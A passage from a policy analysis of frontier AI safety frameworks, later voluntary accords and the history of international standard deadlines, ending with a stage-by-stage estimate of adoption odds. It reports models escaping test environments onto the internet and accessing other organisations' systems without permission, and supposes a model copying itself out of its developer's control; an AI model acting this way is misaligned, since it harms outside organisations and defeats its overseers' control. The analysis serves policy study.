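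The 60 per cent figure understates coverage, at least outside China. The twelve companies with frameworks included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, whose models account for much of the use of frontier AI in the West. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, and DeepSeek was not a signatory. But DeepSeek and other Chinese firms made similar promises at home, according to an article linked from METR's list, so they may have had safety rules despite their absence from the count.

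### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which of nine common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained. The table shows the six elements most relevant to the Seoul promises.

| Element | Frameworks, of 12 | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
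| Protection of the model against theft | 11 | Naver |
| Conditions for stopping release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 | – |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had a framework with all nine elements on METR's list. These six companies were 30 per cent of the twenty signatories and half of those that had published a framework. The Seoul text did not require all nine elements, but it did require thresholds and a commitment to stop both development and release in the extreme case. Only the same six companies had all of these.

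Even that count is generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present without grading it. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) gives the grades that the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, assigned to the first sixteen signatories. Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta was one of the ten, but ten months later METR found all nine elements in its framework.

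The Midas Project found the thresholds vague at every company. It campaigns for stricter safety practices and may therefore grade harshly, but a Federation of American Scientists article, also linked from METR's list, similarly criticizes poorly specified thresholds.

The wording of the biological weapons thresholds quoted by METR can affect which models cross them. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks how far AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. Suppose a new model can help a novice make a known toxin, and a rival's free model already gives the same help. The new model crosses OpenAI's threshold, because no such help existed in 2021, but it may not cross Meta's if "uniquely" means compared with everything already available. On that reading, each dangerous model a competitor releases makes the next one easier to approve.

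A measurable threshold is also only as reliable as the test used to check it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites a finding by Lukošiūtė and Swanda that even sophisticated tests of a model's abilities miss much of the real-world risk, particularly when an adversary is involved.

There is little evidence on whether the frameworks prevent harm. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. All three are among the six companies with the fullest frameworks, so having a full framework did not guarantee that a company could contain a model during testing. The frameworks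 may still have prevented worse incidents, and a company without one might not have noticed or reported what its models did.

### Anthropic's revised pledge

The Seoul commitment to stop was bound to be the hardest to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with the best grade from the Midas Project, rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

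By most accounts, Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, the technology still advances, customers and researchers move to its rivals, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The argument has some force, since one company's pause does nothing about the models others are building. It also serves Anthropic's interests, because it removes a constraint in exactly the situation where keeping it would have cost the company money.

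Mengesha notes that the older policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. The revision followed the procedure agreed in Seoul if Anthropic published its reasons, but it is hard to reconcile with the commitment not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control, because that commitment has no exception for a close race.

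If three developers are within two months of one another and each will pause only if it is well ahead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together. The European regulators who waited for the United States before tightening their trading rules had a similar problem. A company could instead promise to pause if its closest rivals also did, and it would give up little if they refused. But such a promise works only if the rivals make it too and somebody can check that they have stopped.

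### The coordination gap

Mengesha's argument concerns a different coordination failure. The frameworks mostly address prevention, and each describes what one company will do with its own models. They are of little help if prevention fails and several organisations have to respond at once.

If intruders copy a developer's model and run it on rented computers, the developer can fix the flaw in its own security but cannot switch off the copy. A cloud company could refuse to run the copy if it knew how to recognize it, and other developers could check whether the same intruders had entered their networks. Unless a plan assigns these tasks beforehand, people will have to work out whom to contact while the attack is under way.

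Mengesha gives other cases that fall between the categories in current frameworks, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further, or a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.

This kind of preparation is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid, so Mengesha expects companies to spend too little on it. He cites experiments based on climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know how much money is needed.

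For example, suppose five companies can each spend $10 million on shared defences, and each will lose $30 million if a disaster happens. If they know that $50 million will prevent it and each expects the other four to pay, each should pay too, because its $10 million saves it $30 million. But if the amount needed is equally likely to be any multiple of $10 million up to $100 million, each payment reduces the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, which is worth $3 million to the company making it. Nobody pays, even though five payments together would halve the risk and save each company an expected $15 million for its $10 million.

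As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would describe possible emergencies. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans for how they would respond to each one and what would trigger their response. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Parts of this proposal have precedents. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents.

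The registry would address only part of the problem in the example, because each company would learn what the other four intend to do but not how much defence is enough. Mengesha acknowledges that companies resist fixed triggers because vagueness leaves them room to bargain with regulators and competitors. They would presumably resist filing precise plans for the same reason, unless the authority offered something in return. He suggests lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts.

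An advantage of the proposal is that companies do not have to agree on how likely a disaster is. A developer that thinks a stolen model would do little harm can still say whom it would contact if one were stolen.

### Three pledges in ten weeks

After the incidents of summer 2026, companies made three new sets of promises in quick succession. The table gives the position in early December.

| | White House Accord | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
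|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 4 December |
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed, apparently without signing |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None |
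| Main absentees | Amazon, Microsoft | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI; the United States and China | Meta and xAI |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Check on compliance | An auditor hired by the company and a committee of its board | National authorities, with no procedure given | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all three columns, and no Chinese developer is in any of them.

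The White House Accord calls for a company to monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor to check it again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting where six companies signed it, but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

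President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light, voluntary approach. Trump then set up a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, but in early October it had no stated role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

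The task force and the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines when they met on 3 December. By the end of the year each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. The White House's wording is softer in places. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January.

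These deadlines are still an improvement on Seoul, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to find out what the auditor did. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord sets no single testing method and no common auditor. One company's auditor could try to make a model break out of its test environment while another's could read the company's policies, and both companies would have met the deadline. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could close this gap, but they have set no date for finishing them.

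The official text of the Paris Declaration, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. In early reports, BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies, and NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) named the tenth company as Sakana AI, which the official text does not list.

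The Paris Declaration comes closest to a shared technical standard. Its signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also agree to publish test results, except sensitive findings, in a standard format and to build a shared collection of testing tools. These commitments would allow comparisons between two companies' models, which the separate frameworks do not.

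The signatories also addressed part of the coordination problem by committing to share information on serious incidents and develop early warning systems. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". An alert that does not reach Google, Meta or xAI would miss some of the companies most likely to need it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in an interview that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

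The Dumfries House Principles are the least specific of the three. King Charles III brought AI executives together in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the ten principles in December after confidential discussions with the executives. The principles include human control over AI, a fair sharing of its benefits, and systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the aim was not to prescribe a regulatory system.

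Press reports disagree on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls them signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that they helped to write the principles and agreed to them but that none had formally signed. This makes little practical difference, because the principles require no reports and set no dates, so a developer could support all ten without changing anything it does. Their main use may be political. They call for international agreement on red lines, such as self-replicating AI, and the British government hopes to have a global agreement ready by the G20 summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

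### When promises became law

California's Senate Bill 53 made much of the Seoul promise compulsory. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by METR. By most accounts, the law applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and took effect on 1 January 2026, nineteen months after Seoul and a little over two years after the first framework.

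Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework risked bad publicity. Under the law, the state can now also take it to court. The penalty usually quoted is up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full rules. A fine of that size is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a model worth billions, though a public lawsuit might worry its customers and investors.

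California's law, however, lets each developer choose its own thresholds, provided it describes how it defines and assesses them. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's revision came eight weeks after the law took effect. Requiring companies to keep their promises can also encourage them to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

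European rules leave companies somewhat less freedom. Developers that sign the Code of Practice must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. A company whose model has passed every level would have to add a higher one, so that there is still a point at which it must act. The AI Act also binds companies that made no commitments in Seoul.

Neither set of rules does much to close the coordination gap. By most accounts, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state would then learn of a stolen model, but the cloud companies and rival developers who could help contain it may not.

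## What separated the adoptions that met their dates from those that did not

Ten of the first sixteen AI companies, or 63 per cent, had complied by the Seoul deadline, and ten months later the number was still ten. For the ship security code, 56 per cent of ships had complied by the deadline and about 90 per cent within three months after it. The companies had the easier task, since shipowners had to train crews and pass an inspection as well as write a plan.

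### The seven cases side by side

The table gives the ozone and bank capital cases two rows each, because each had two deadlines with different results.

| Case | Text agreed | Deadline | Who had to adopt | Adopted on the day | Near-complete adoption | Route | Enforcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment | 1978 | October 1983 | Oil tankers of 20,000 tonnes or more | Unknown | Unknown | Treaty | Ports can detain ships | Less oil from ballast; other discharges continued |
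| CFCs, developed countries | 1987; end date brought forward in 1992 | January 1996 | Developed countries | Most | Around 2000 | Treaty with binding adjustments | Limits on trade with non-parties | World CFC use down by over 95% |
| CFCs, developing countries | 1987; end date set in 1990 | January 2010 | Developing countries | Nearly all, by their own reports | 2010, apart from later illegal production | Treaty with binding adjustments | Trade limits, plus funding | Included in the row above |
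| Ship and port security code | December 2002 | July 2004 | 22,539 ships and 7,974 port facilities | 56% of ships, 53–69% of port facilities | September 2004 (90%) | Tacit acceptance | Ports can delay or refuse ships | Unknown |
| Basel III, first package | December 2010 | January 2013 | 27 jurisdictions | 11 | Early 2014 | National rules | Published reviews | Banks hold more capital; effect on crises unclear |
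| Basel III, final package | December 2017 to January 2019 | January 2023, moved from 2022 | 27 jurisdictions | Unknown, probably under 40% | Not reached; 9 had every part in September 2025 | National rules | Published reviews | Too early |
| Quantum-resistant encryption | August 2024 | 2030 to 2035 | Mainly public bodies and critical infrastructure | Not due; in March 2026, 49% of measured web domains for key exchange, none for signatures | Not reached | Voluntary standard, binding on US agencies | None for most adopters | Unknown until a quantum computer exists |
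| EU AI Act standards | Mostly unfinished | April 2025 for the standards; August 2026, now December 2027, for most duties | Companies selling high-risk AI | No standard existed | Not reached; one standard cited by October 2026 | Law that relies on standards | National authorities, once the duties begin | None yet |
| Frontier AI safety frameworks | May 2024 | February 2025 | 16 companies at first | 10 | Not reached; still 10 in December 2025 | Voluntary pledge | None at the deadline | Unclear |

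The percentages adopted by the deadline measure different things. A ship's certificate means that someone checked the ship, while the Basel figures are counts of national rules and the AI figure is a count of published documents. The CFC results depend on governments' own reports, which omitted the illegal production in China. Only the encryption figures come from observing what the adopters' computers do. No percentage is available for tankers, but Mitchell found that owners obeyed the equipment rule far better than captains obeyed the discharge limits.

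These differences make it pointless to rank 56 per cent against 63 per cent. The time the rest took to adopt is a better guide, because differences in counting could not explain a gap between three months and several years. There is no reliable evidence in any of the cases that adoption was complete on the date itself.

### Testing the usual explanations

A recent disaster is probably the most popular explanation for fast adoption. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, as the United Nations required the Second World War. The security code and the first Basel package fit this well. The American bank failures of 2023 are a counterexample, because regulators proposed new rules within months but failed to get them adopted. Quantum-resistant key exchange reached about half of the measured domains without a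 disaster. But Chesterman is writing about founding institutions, and a standard that uses existing ones may need a smaller shock. When a disaster helps, it seems to do so by weakening the opposition for a few years.

A ready technical solution helped governments bring the double-hull deadline forward, because shipyards already knew how to build the ships. But a ready solution did not always lead to adoption. NIST published the new standards for key exchange and signatures on the same day in August 2024, and by March 2026 almost half of the measured domains used the key exchange standard while none used the signature standards. Governments also agreed to cut CFCs in 1987 without waiting for cheap replacements for every use.

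The shipping cases are the best evidence that standards are more likely to meet their dates when a chokepoint can exclude non-adopters. The IMO warned at the time that ships had reason to avoid ports that broke the security code. The first Basel package is the counterexample, because all 27 jurisdictions adopted its capital rules without having to shut out a foreign bank. A chokepoint also cannot help until governments have adopted the text. The Net-Zero Framework would have relied on the same port inspectors as the tanker rules, but it never came to a vote.

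Cost explains only part of the difference. It fits what happened to the security code and the Net-Zero Framework, since a security plan is cheap and a change of fuel is expensive. But within the tanker treaty, the expensive equipment rule did better than the cheap discharge limits. The AI safety frameworks cost very little to write, yet the last six companies still didn't produce them.

Funding for poorer states seems to have helped with CFCs, since China and India joined the Montreal Protocol after governments created its fund. The security code reached 90 per cent without a comparable fund. Half of the African countries concerned were still missing at that point, so funding might have helped with the last tenth. It would not have helped with the final Basel package, because the most important country missing there is the United States.

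American support is the clearest difference between the security code, which the United States requested, and the Net-Zero Framework, which it fought. But a major power's support is not always enough. The EU wanted its AI standards, paid attention to the drafting and controls access to a very large market, yet the standards were late. American regulators agreed to the final Basel package in the Committee but then failed to get it adopted at home.

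The last possible factor is whether the standard was already drafted when the adoption period began. The EU set dates for its AI duties without a drafted standard and had to postpone them. But regulators had the full text of the final Basel package four years before its revised deadline, and most of them still missed the deadline.

### Three conditions together

Adoption came close to its date when the standard's text was finished at the start, the remaining work fitted into the time allowed, and those who failed to adopt soon lost something they valued. Together, these conditions separate the fast cases from the slow ones better than any single cause does. The third matters less if a few companies can adopt the standard for everyone else, as browser makers and hosting companies did with key exchange.

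| Case | Text finished | Work fitted the time | Quick loss for non-adopters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker equipment on new ships | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently good |
| CFCs, developed countries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Most met the date |
| Security code | Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% within three months |
| Basel III, first package | Yes | Yes | No | Complete within about fifteen months |
| Basel III, final package | Yes | Yes | No | Incomplete after more than three years |
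| Key exchange | Yes | Yes | No, but few had to act | About half, years before the deadlines |
| New signatures | Yes | Unclear | No | None yet |
| EU AI Act standards | No | No | No | Postponed |
| AI safety frameworks | Yes, in outline | Yes | No | 10 of 16, then no change |

The two Basel packages have identical entries but very different results, probably because memories of the 2008 crisis had faded by the second. If so, a disaster could substitute for enforcement, but only for a short time, and planners can't rely on one happening before their deadline. The conditions also don't explain why ten AI companies published frameworks when they faced no penalty. Several had already written one or were working on it, and a company that sells its models as safe has a reputation to protect.

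Some of the entries are debatable. The Montreal Protocol's trade limits applied to countries outside the treaty, so they did much more to make countries join than to make members finish on time. "Work fitted the time" is also easier to judge after a deadline has passed, so the entries would be more convincing if someone had written them down beforehand.

### Chemical labels and health capacities

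This pattern was drawn from the cases above, so it naturally fits most of them. Two other international deadlines test it somewhat more fairly. Both had a finished text and allowed several years for adoption, but neither threatened late adopters with a quick loss. If the pattern holds, both should have missed their dates by a wide margin.

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is a United Nations standard for labelling chemicals. It assigns the same symbols and warnings to the same hazards everywhere, so that a worker opening an imported drum can tell whether the contents are toxic or flammable. In September 2002, governments asked for the system to be fully operational by 2008. Experts agreed on the first edition three months later.

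UNITAR (2008), the UN training institute that helps governments adopt the GHS, reported that many countries were still in the initial stages in 2008, the target year. Foster and Szczepanik (2008), in *Crawling to adopt global hazcom unity*, called the date overly optimistic for North America. By April 2017, 50 countries, or 26 per cent of UN members, had written the whole GHS into national law, and 15 more had written in part of it. UNITAR (2025) reported that the GHS was still not operational in more than 120 countries, so seventeen years after the target it was operational in at most 73 of the 193 UN members, or 38 per cent. Governments have since agreed on a new target of 2030.

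Counts of countries "working on" the system were a poor guide to adoption. UNITAR (2007) put the number at 65. Eighteen years later, a statement to the UN's Economic and Social Council gave a similar figure, over 70, for countries that had adopted the system or were working to do so (ECOSOC, 2025).

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set the second deadline. The 2005 version required each government to build "core capacities" to detect, report and respond to disease outbreaks, including laboratories and trained staff. These were due by June 2012, five years after the regulations took effect. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) reports that 42 of 193 states, or 22 per cent, declared that they had met the deadline. By November 2014 the number was 64, or 33 per cent. That was a rise of 11 percentage points in 29 months,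 whereas the share of ships with security certificates rose by 34 points in less than three months.

Extensions were easy to get. WHO granted 118 states two more years in 2012. When 81 asked for another two years, a review committee recommended that WHO grant every request, including later ones and those without a plan. Another 48 states had not told WHO what they intended to do. One obstacle the committee listed was that governments were focusing on extending the deadline instead of building the capacities. The committee met during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so even an ongoing disaster did not lead it to recommend holding states to the deadline.

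The health regulations and the security code both gave ports new duties, so ports allow a rough comparison between the two. Nine in ten port facilities had an approved security plan 21 months after governments adopted the code. WHO's committee still described health capacities at ports, airports and land crossings as a major challenge nine years after governments adopted the regulations. A port without a security plan risked losing ships, while one without a health unit could wait for its government's next extension. The health work was also harder, because a port can write a plan much faster than it can train a medical team.

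Legal force made little difference. The binding health regulations and the voluntary labelling system both missed their dates. Governments can change the text of the health regulations quickly. According to Third World Network, a campaign group, the 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, about sixteen months after their adoption, with 11 rejections.

So the pattern holds, but it left out a government's ability to do the work, which both cases suggest also matters. A regional breakdown on ICAO's website shows that 23 of the 55 European states had met the health target by June 2012, but none of the 47 African states had. Chemical labelling was also more common in countries with effective governments. FAO's *Institutional aspects of the GHS* gives missing legal systems as a reason for delay in low- and middle-income countries. Barbados completed a detailed plan in 2013 but lacked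 the political approval, money and staff to carry out most of it.

Outside help worked when it continued for years. Zambia, one of two African countries with the full labelling system in 2017, had received donor support through several projects over about a decade. Countries with weak capacity could also adopt standards by joining a trade bloc. The EU's 28 members made up more than half of the 50 countries with full adoption, and Armenia and Kyrgyzstan adopted the system through joint rules with their neighbours. A single EU regulation also produced much of the jump in Basel adoption in 2025.

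Capacity alone can't explain which adoptions met their dates, since more than half of the European states missed the health target. The United States, Japan and Australia had only partly applied the labelling system by 2017, mostly in industrial workplaces. Countries' willingness to ratify chemicals treaties also poorly predicted whether they had adopted the labels, presumably because ratifying a treaty costs a ministry much less than running a working inspection system.

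Because both cases are failures, they support the idea that deadlines without consequences tend to slip, but they can't show that a standard meeting all three conditions will succeed. Showing that would take a successful adoption from outside the cases used to identify the pattern.

### Problems with learning from famous cases

Nine cases are too few to settle much about seven possible causes. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, most of which do not appear in the table. Another combination of causes could probably explain the outcomes about as well.

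The sample also favours standards that people remember. The Montreal Protocol, for example, has a large literature partly because it worked. Suppose governments set dates for 100 standards and 20 meet them. If historians write about 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures, a reader will find 24 cases with a success rate of 67 per cent, although the true rate is 20 per cent.

This bias affects which causes seem important as well as the success rate. Many forgotten standards may have had a chokepoint or a powerful sponsor and failed anyway, in which case these conditions matter less than they appear to. The two extra cases reduce the problem slightly, but they are well-documented failures of large UN programmes, so they are not typical either.

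The people who set deadlines usually had some idea of what was achievable, so meeting a date can reflect good forecasting as much as fast adoption. Governments gave ports eighteen months for work that was mostly plans and training, and they chose 1996 as the deadline for CFCs when replacements were already on the way. The committee that wrote the EU's quality management standard for AI missed its deadline, but it would have finished early if it had been given three and a half years.

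Comparing the time taken avoids some of this. The security code took about 21 months to go from agreed text to 90 per cent adoption, and the first Basel package took a little over three years to reach all its members. But a generous deadline may slow people down, so these times may also depend on the dates governments chose.

### Whether past agreements are a guide to AI

Researchers disagree about whether any of this history applies to AI. Those who think it does have mostly looked at international organisations. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed four possible bodies, each with precedents. One would set international safety standards for advanced models, help countries adopt them and perhaps check compliance, like the bodies for civil aviation and nuclear energy. Ho and colleagues doubted that such a body could keep its standards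 current with AI, and they left open how to persuade countries to take part.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports. Its main lesson is that an agreement needs a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff while it was a member. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, can demand access at short notice. The five agreements also suggest that deciding by consensus leads to gridlock and that benefits, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy, encourage states to join.

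The table supports the lesson about checking, with two qualifications. First, official systems often miss violations. Air monitoring stations detected the new CFC-11, Soviet defectors exposed the weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. An AI agreement should therefore protect whistleblowers and give access to outside researchers as well as inspectors. Second, checking achieves little if no one acts on the findings. The EU, for example, kept its exemption for derivatives after Basel reviewers criticised it.

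The evidence on voting is more mixed. Majority voting helped governments tighten the ozone rules, which fits the warning about consensus, but it did not protect the Net-Zero Framework from a procedural motion. The ozone fund is good evidence that benefits can bring in poorer countries. But the states that matter most for frontier AI are rich, and it is unclear what an agreement could offer them that they don't already have.

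On the other side, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and finds AI harder to control on all eight. The paper is preliminary, and its single author wrote it with AI assistance, but two of its arguments deserve an answer.

An army that gives up chemical weapons can achieve most of the same aims with conventional ones, but Dasdan argues that a company or country that holds back on AI has no such substitute and falls behind permanently. AI also differs from nuclear weapons, which had little commercial value, so governments only had to deal with military rivalry. With AI, companies competing for customers and governments competing for military advantage would each keep racing even if the other stopped, so an agreement would have to restrain both at once.

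The argument about substitutes applies to standards that require companies to give something up, and most of those in the table did not. A tanker with ballast tanks still carries oil, and a bank with more capital still lends. The CFC phase-out did require this, and substitutes were important there. The Seoul commitments contain both kinds of promise. Ten companies published a framework without losing ground to competitors. The promise to stop development if a model is too dangerous has fared worse, and Anthropic qualified its version in 2026 because its competitors might not stop.

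A standard that only requires testing therefore seems much less vulnerable to Dasdan's objection than a pause is. The objection still has some force, because a test matters only if a developer has to act when its model fails. If the flaw is hard to fix, the developer must hold the model back while others release theirs, and the lack of a substitute becomes a problem again. This would presumably happen most often with the most dangerous models.

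Companies and governments can also both have reasons to support a standard. Companies moved to quantum-resistant key exchange to protect customers, while governments wanted it to protect secrets, and neither had to persuade the other. Both also have reasons to protect AI models against theft, since a developer whose model is stolen loses money and its government may lose a military advantage. More of the frameworks that METR examined covered theft than had conditions for stopping development. Whether incentives favour a standard depends on what it requires, so Dasdan's second argument is strong against limits on what AI can do but weak against measures that also protect the developer.

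Dasdan also combines the obstacles into a "Tragedy Index", on which transformative AI scores about 4,000 and climate change and bank runs each score roughly 1,000. Deposit insurance has made runs by ordinary savers rare in many countries, while climate change remains unsolved, so similar scores evidently don't mean that two problems are equally hard to fix.

Dasdan and Chesterman disagree more directly about chokepoints. Dasdan says that AI has low barriers to entry and that nobody can verify what happens in software. Chesterman says that computing power, cloud services and model development are concentrated in a few firms in a few countries. The cost of building a given model falls over time, so both can be partly right, with concentration greatest for the newest models. That would make frontier AI more like shipping than Dasdan suggests.

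The comparison with tankers is imperfect because different parties control the chokepoints. Governments that wanted the tanker rules could enforce them in their own ports, whereas many AI chokepoints belong to companies that a standard would have to bind. Network companies such as Cloudflare used their position to spread the new key exchange, but doing so cost them little and pleased their customers. AI companies may be less helpful with a standard that delays their own products.

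Governments still have some power of their own. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and in January 2025 it added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. Chesterman notes that the next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to withdraw it. Tanker owners had a reason to comply early because they could expect the equipment rule to last, but an AI company has much less reason to do so if it expects the rule to be withdrawn after the next election.

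## How the length of the horizon changes the estimate for a frontier AI standard

A treaty usually outlasts an election better than an export rule does, but countries are slow to join treaties. Between 1950 and 2000 governments opened 255 environmental treaties for ratification. In each of the first few years, a country that had not yet ratified a given treaty had about a 2 per cent chance of doing so. Its chance of ratifying within three years was therefore

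1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

or about 6 per cent. From the fifth year the yearly chance fell to around 1 per cent, so the total after ten years was still only 13 per cent.

These figures are a poor guide to an urgent treaty on AI. All 255 treaties were legally open to every country, but more than half had a regional focus. Bolivia, for example, is counted as failing to ratify an agreement on the coasts of the North-East Atlantic, which it has no reason to join. Large and rich countries also ratified far more often than others. By 2000 France and Germany had each ratified 52 per cent of the treaties, the United States 29 per cent and China 20 per cent, while the average country had ratified 14 per cent. Urgency also affects how fast countries ratify. The Montreal Protocol had 30 ratifications in under sixteen months, whereas the average treaty had eight after two years.

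Ratifications also come in clusters. A country's odds of ratifying were about 35 per cent higher when the share of its region that had already ratified was ten percentage points higher. Countries may influence one another, or neighbours may simply have similar interests. Either way, the average combines a few treaties that spread quickly with many that hardly spread at all.

In one respect the average is too optimistic, because it covers only treaties that governments had finished negotiating.

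An emergency speeds up the signing of a treaty more than its ratification. Elsig and Milewicz's *The Politics of Treaty Signature* describes how a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism went from 42 to 131 signatories in the three months after the attacks of September 2001, but many of them then took a long time to ratify it. The paper also found, across 52 treaties from 1990 to 2005, that countries more involved in the negotiations were more likely to sign, but not necessarily to ratify. Diplomats who helped write a treaty want their governments to sign it, but ratification depends on parliaments and interest groups at home. After an AI disaster, governments might therefore sign an agreement within months but take years to be bound by it.

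### A stage-by-stage estimate

One can estimate the chance of finishing by a given date by listing the stages of the work and putting a range on how long each will take, instead of averaging over past treaties. For example, a standard might require developers to run a shared set of tests on every frontier model before release. Adoption would be complete when nine in ten members of a group run the tests and an outsider has confirmed it.

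The estimate covers the leading firms, the host states and all 193 members of the United Nations. The leading firms are about ten developers outside China. Chinese companies are excluded because they would probably need their government's approval to join. The host states are the countries where frontier developers are based, above all the United States and China.

Once a group has agreed to have a common standard, its members write the text and check that the tests are reliable. They then make the standard binding, through contracts for firms and laws for states. They can train testers and equip laboratories at the same time. When both strands are finished, developers run the first tests and outsiders check the results. The working time after agreement is therefore

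*w* = the longer of (text + binding) and (laboratories), plus first checks

Every number in the next table is an assumption. Each cell gives a fast, a middle and a slow case, in months.

| Stage | Leading firms | Host states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the text and check the tests | 4 / 12 / 20 | 12 / 24 / 36 | 24 / 36 / 48 |
| Make it binding | 1 / 2 / 4 | 6 / 12 / 24 | 36 / 96 / 192 |
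| Prepare testers and laboratories, in parallel | 4 / 9 / 18 | 12 / 30 / 48 | 60 / 120 / 240 |
| Run and check the first tests | 3 / 6 / 6 | 6 / 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 / 24 |
| Working time (*w*) | 8 / 20 / 30 | 24 / 48 / 72 | 72 / 144 / 264 |

Judging by the EU's Code of Practice, which took nine months, agreeing on a text in four months would be very fast. The scenario in which all states adopt the standard within six years assumes a procedure like tacit acceptance, which no AI treaty yet includes.

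Two more assumptions concern politics. The first is the chance (*h*) that a group which has not yet agreed to have a standard does so in a given year. The estimate uses 40 per cent for firms and 10 per cent for both groups of states, because a worldwide standard for frontier AI would mean little without the host states. The second is a 70 per cent chance (*q*) that the effort then survives, with no important member leaving before the end. The chance of finishing within *T* years is

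*P* = *q* × [1 − (1 − *h*)^(*T* − *w*)]

with *w* in years. If the work takes longer than the time available, *P* is zero. What slows one stage often slows the others, so the estimate treats fast, middle and slow as three scenarios and gives them equal weight.

If host states have ten years, the fast scenario leaves eight years to reach agreement. The chance of agreeing in that time is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 40 per cent. The middle scenario gives 33 per cent and the slow one 24 per cent. The average of the three is 32 per cent.

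| Chance of adoption within | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firms | 4% | 33% | 69% |
| Host states | 0 | 2% | 32% |
| All states | 0 | 0 | 8% |

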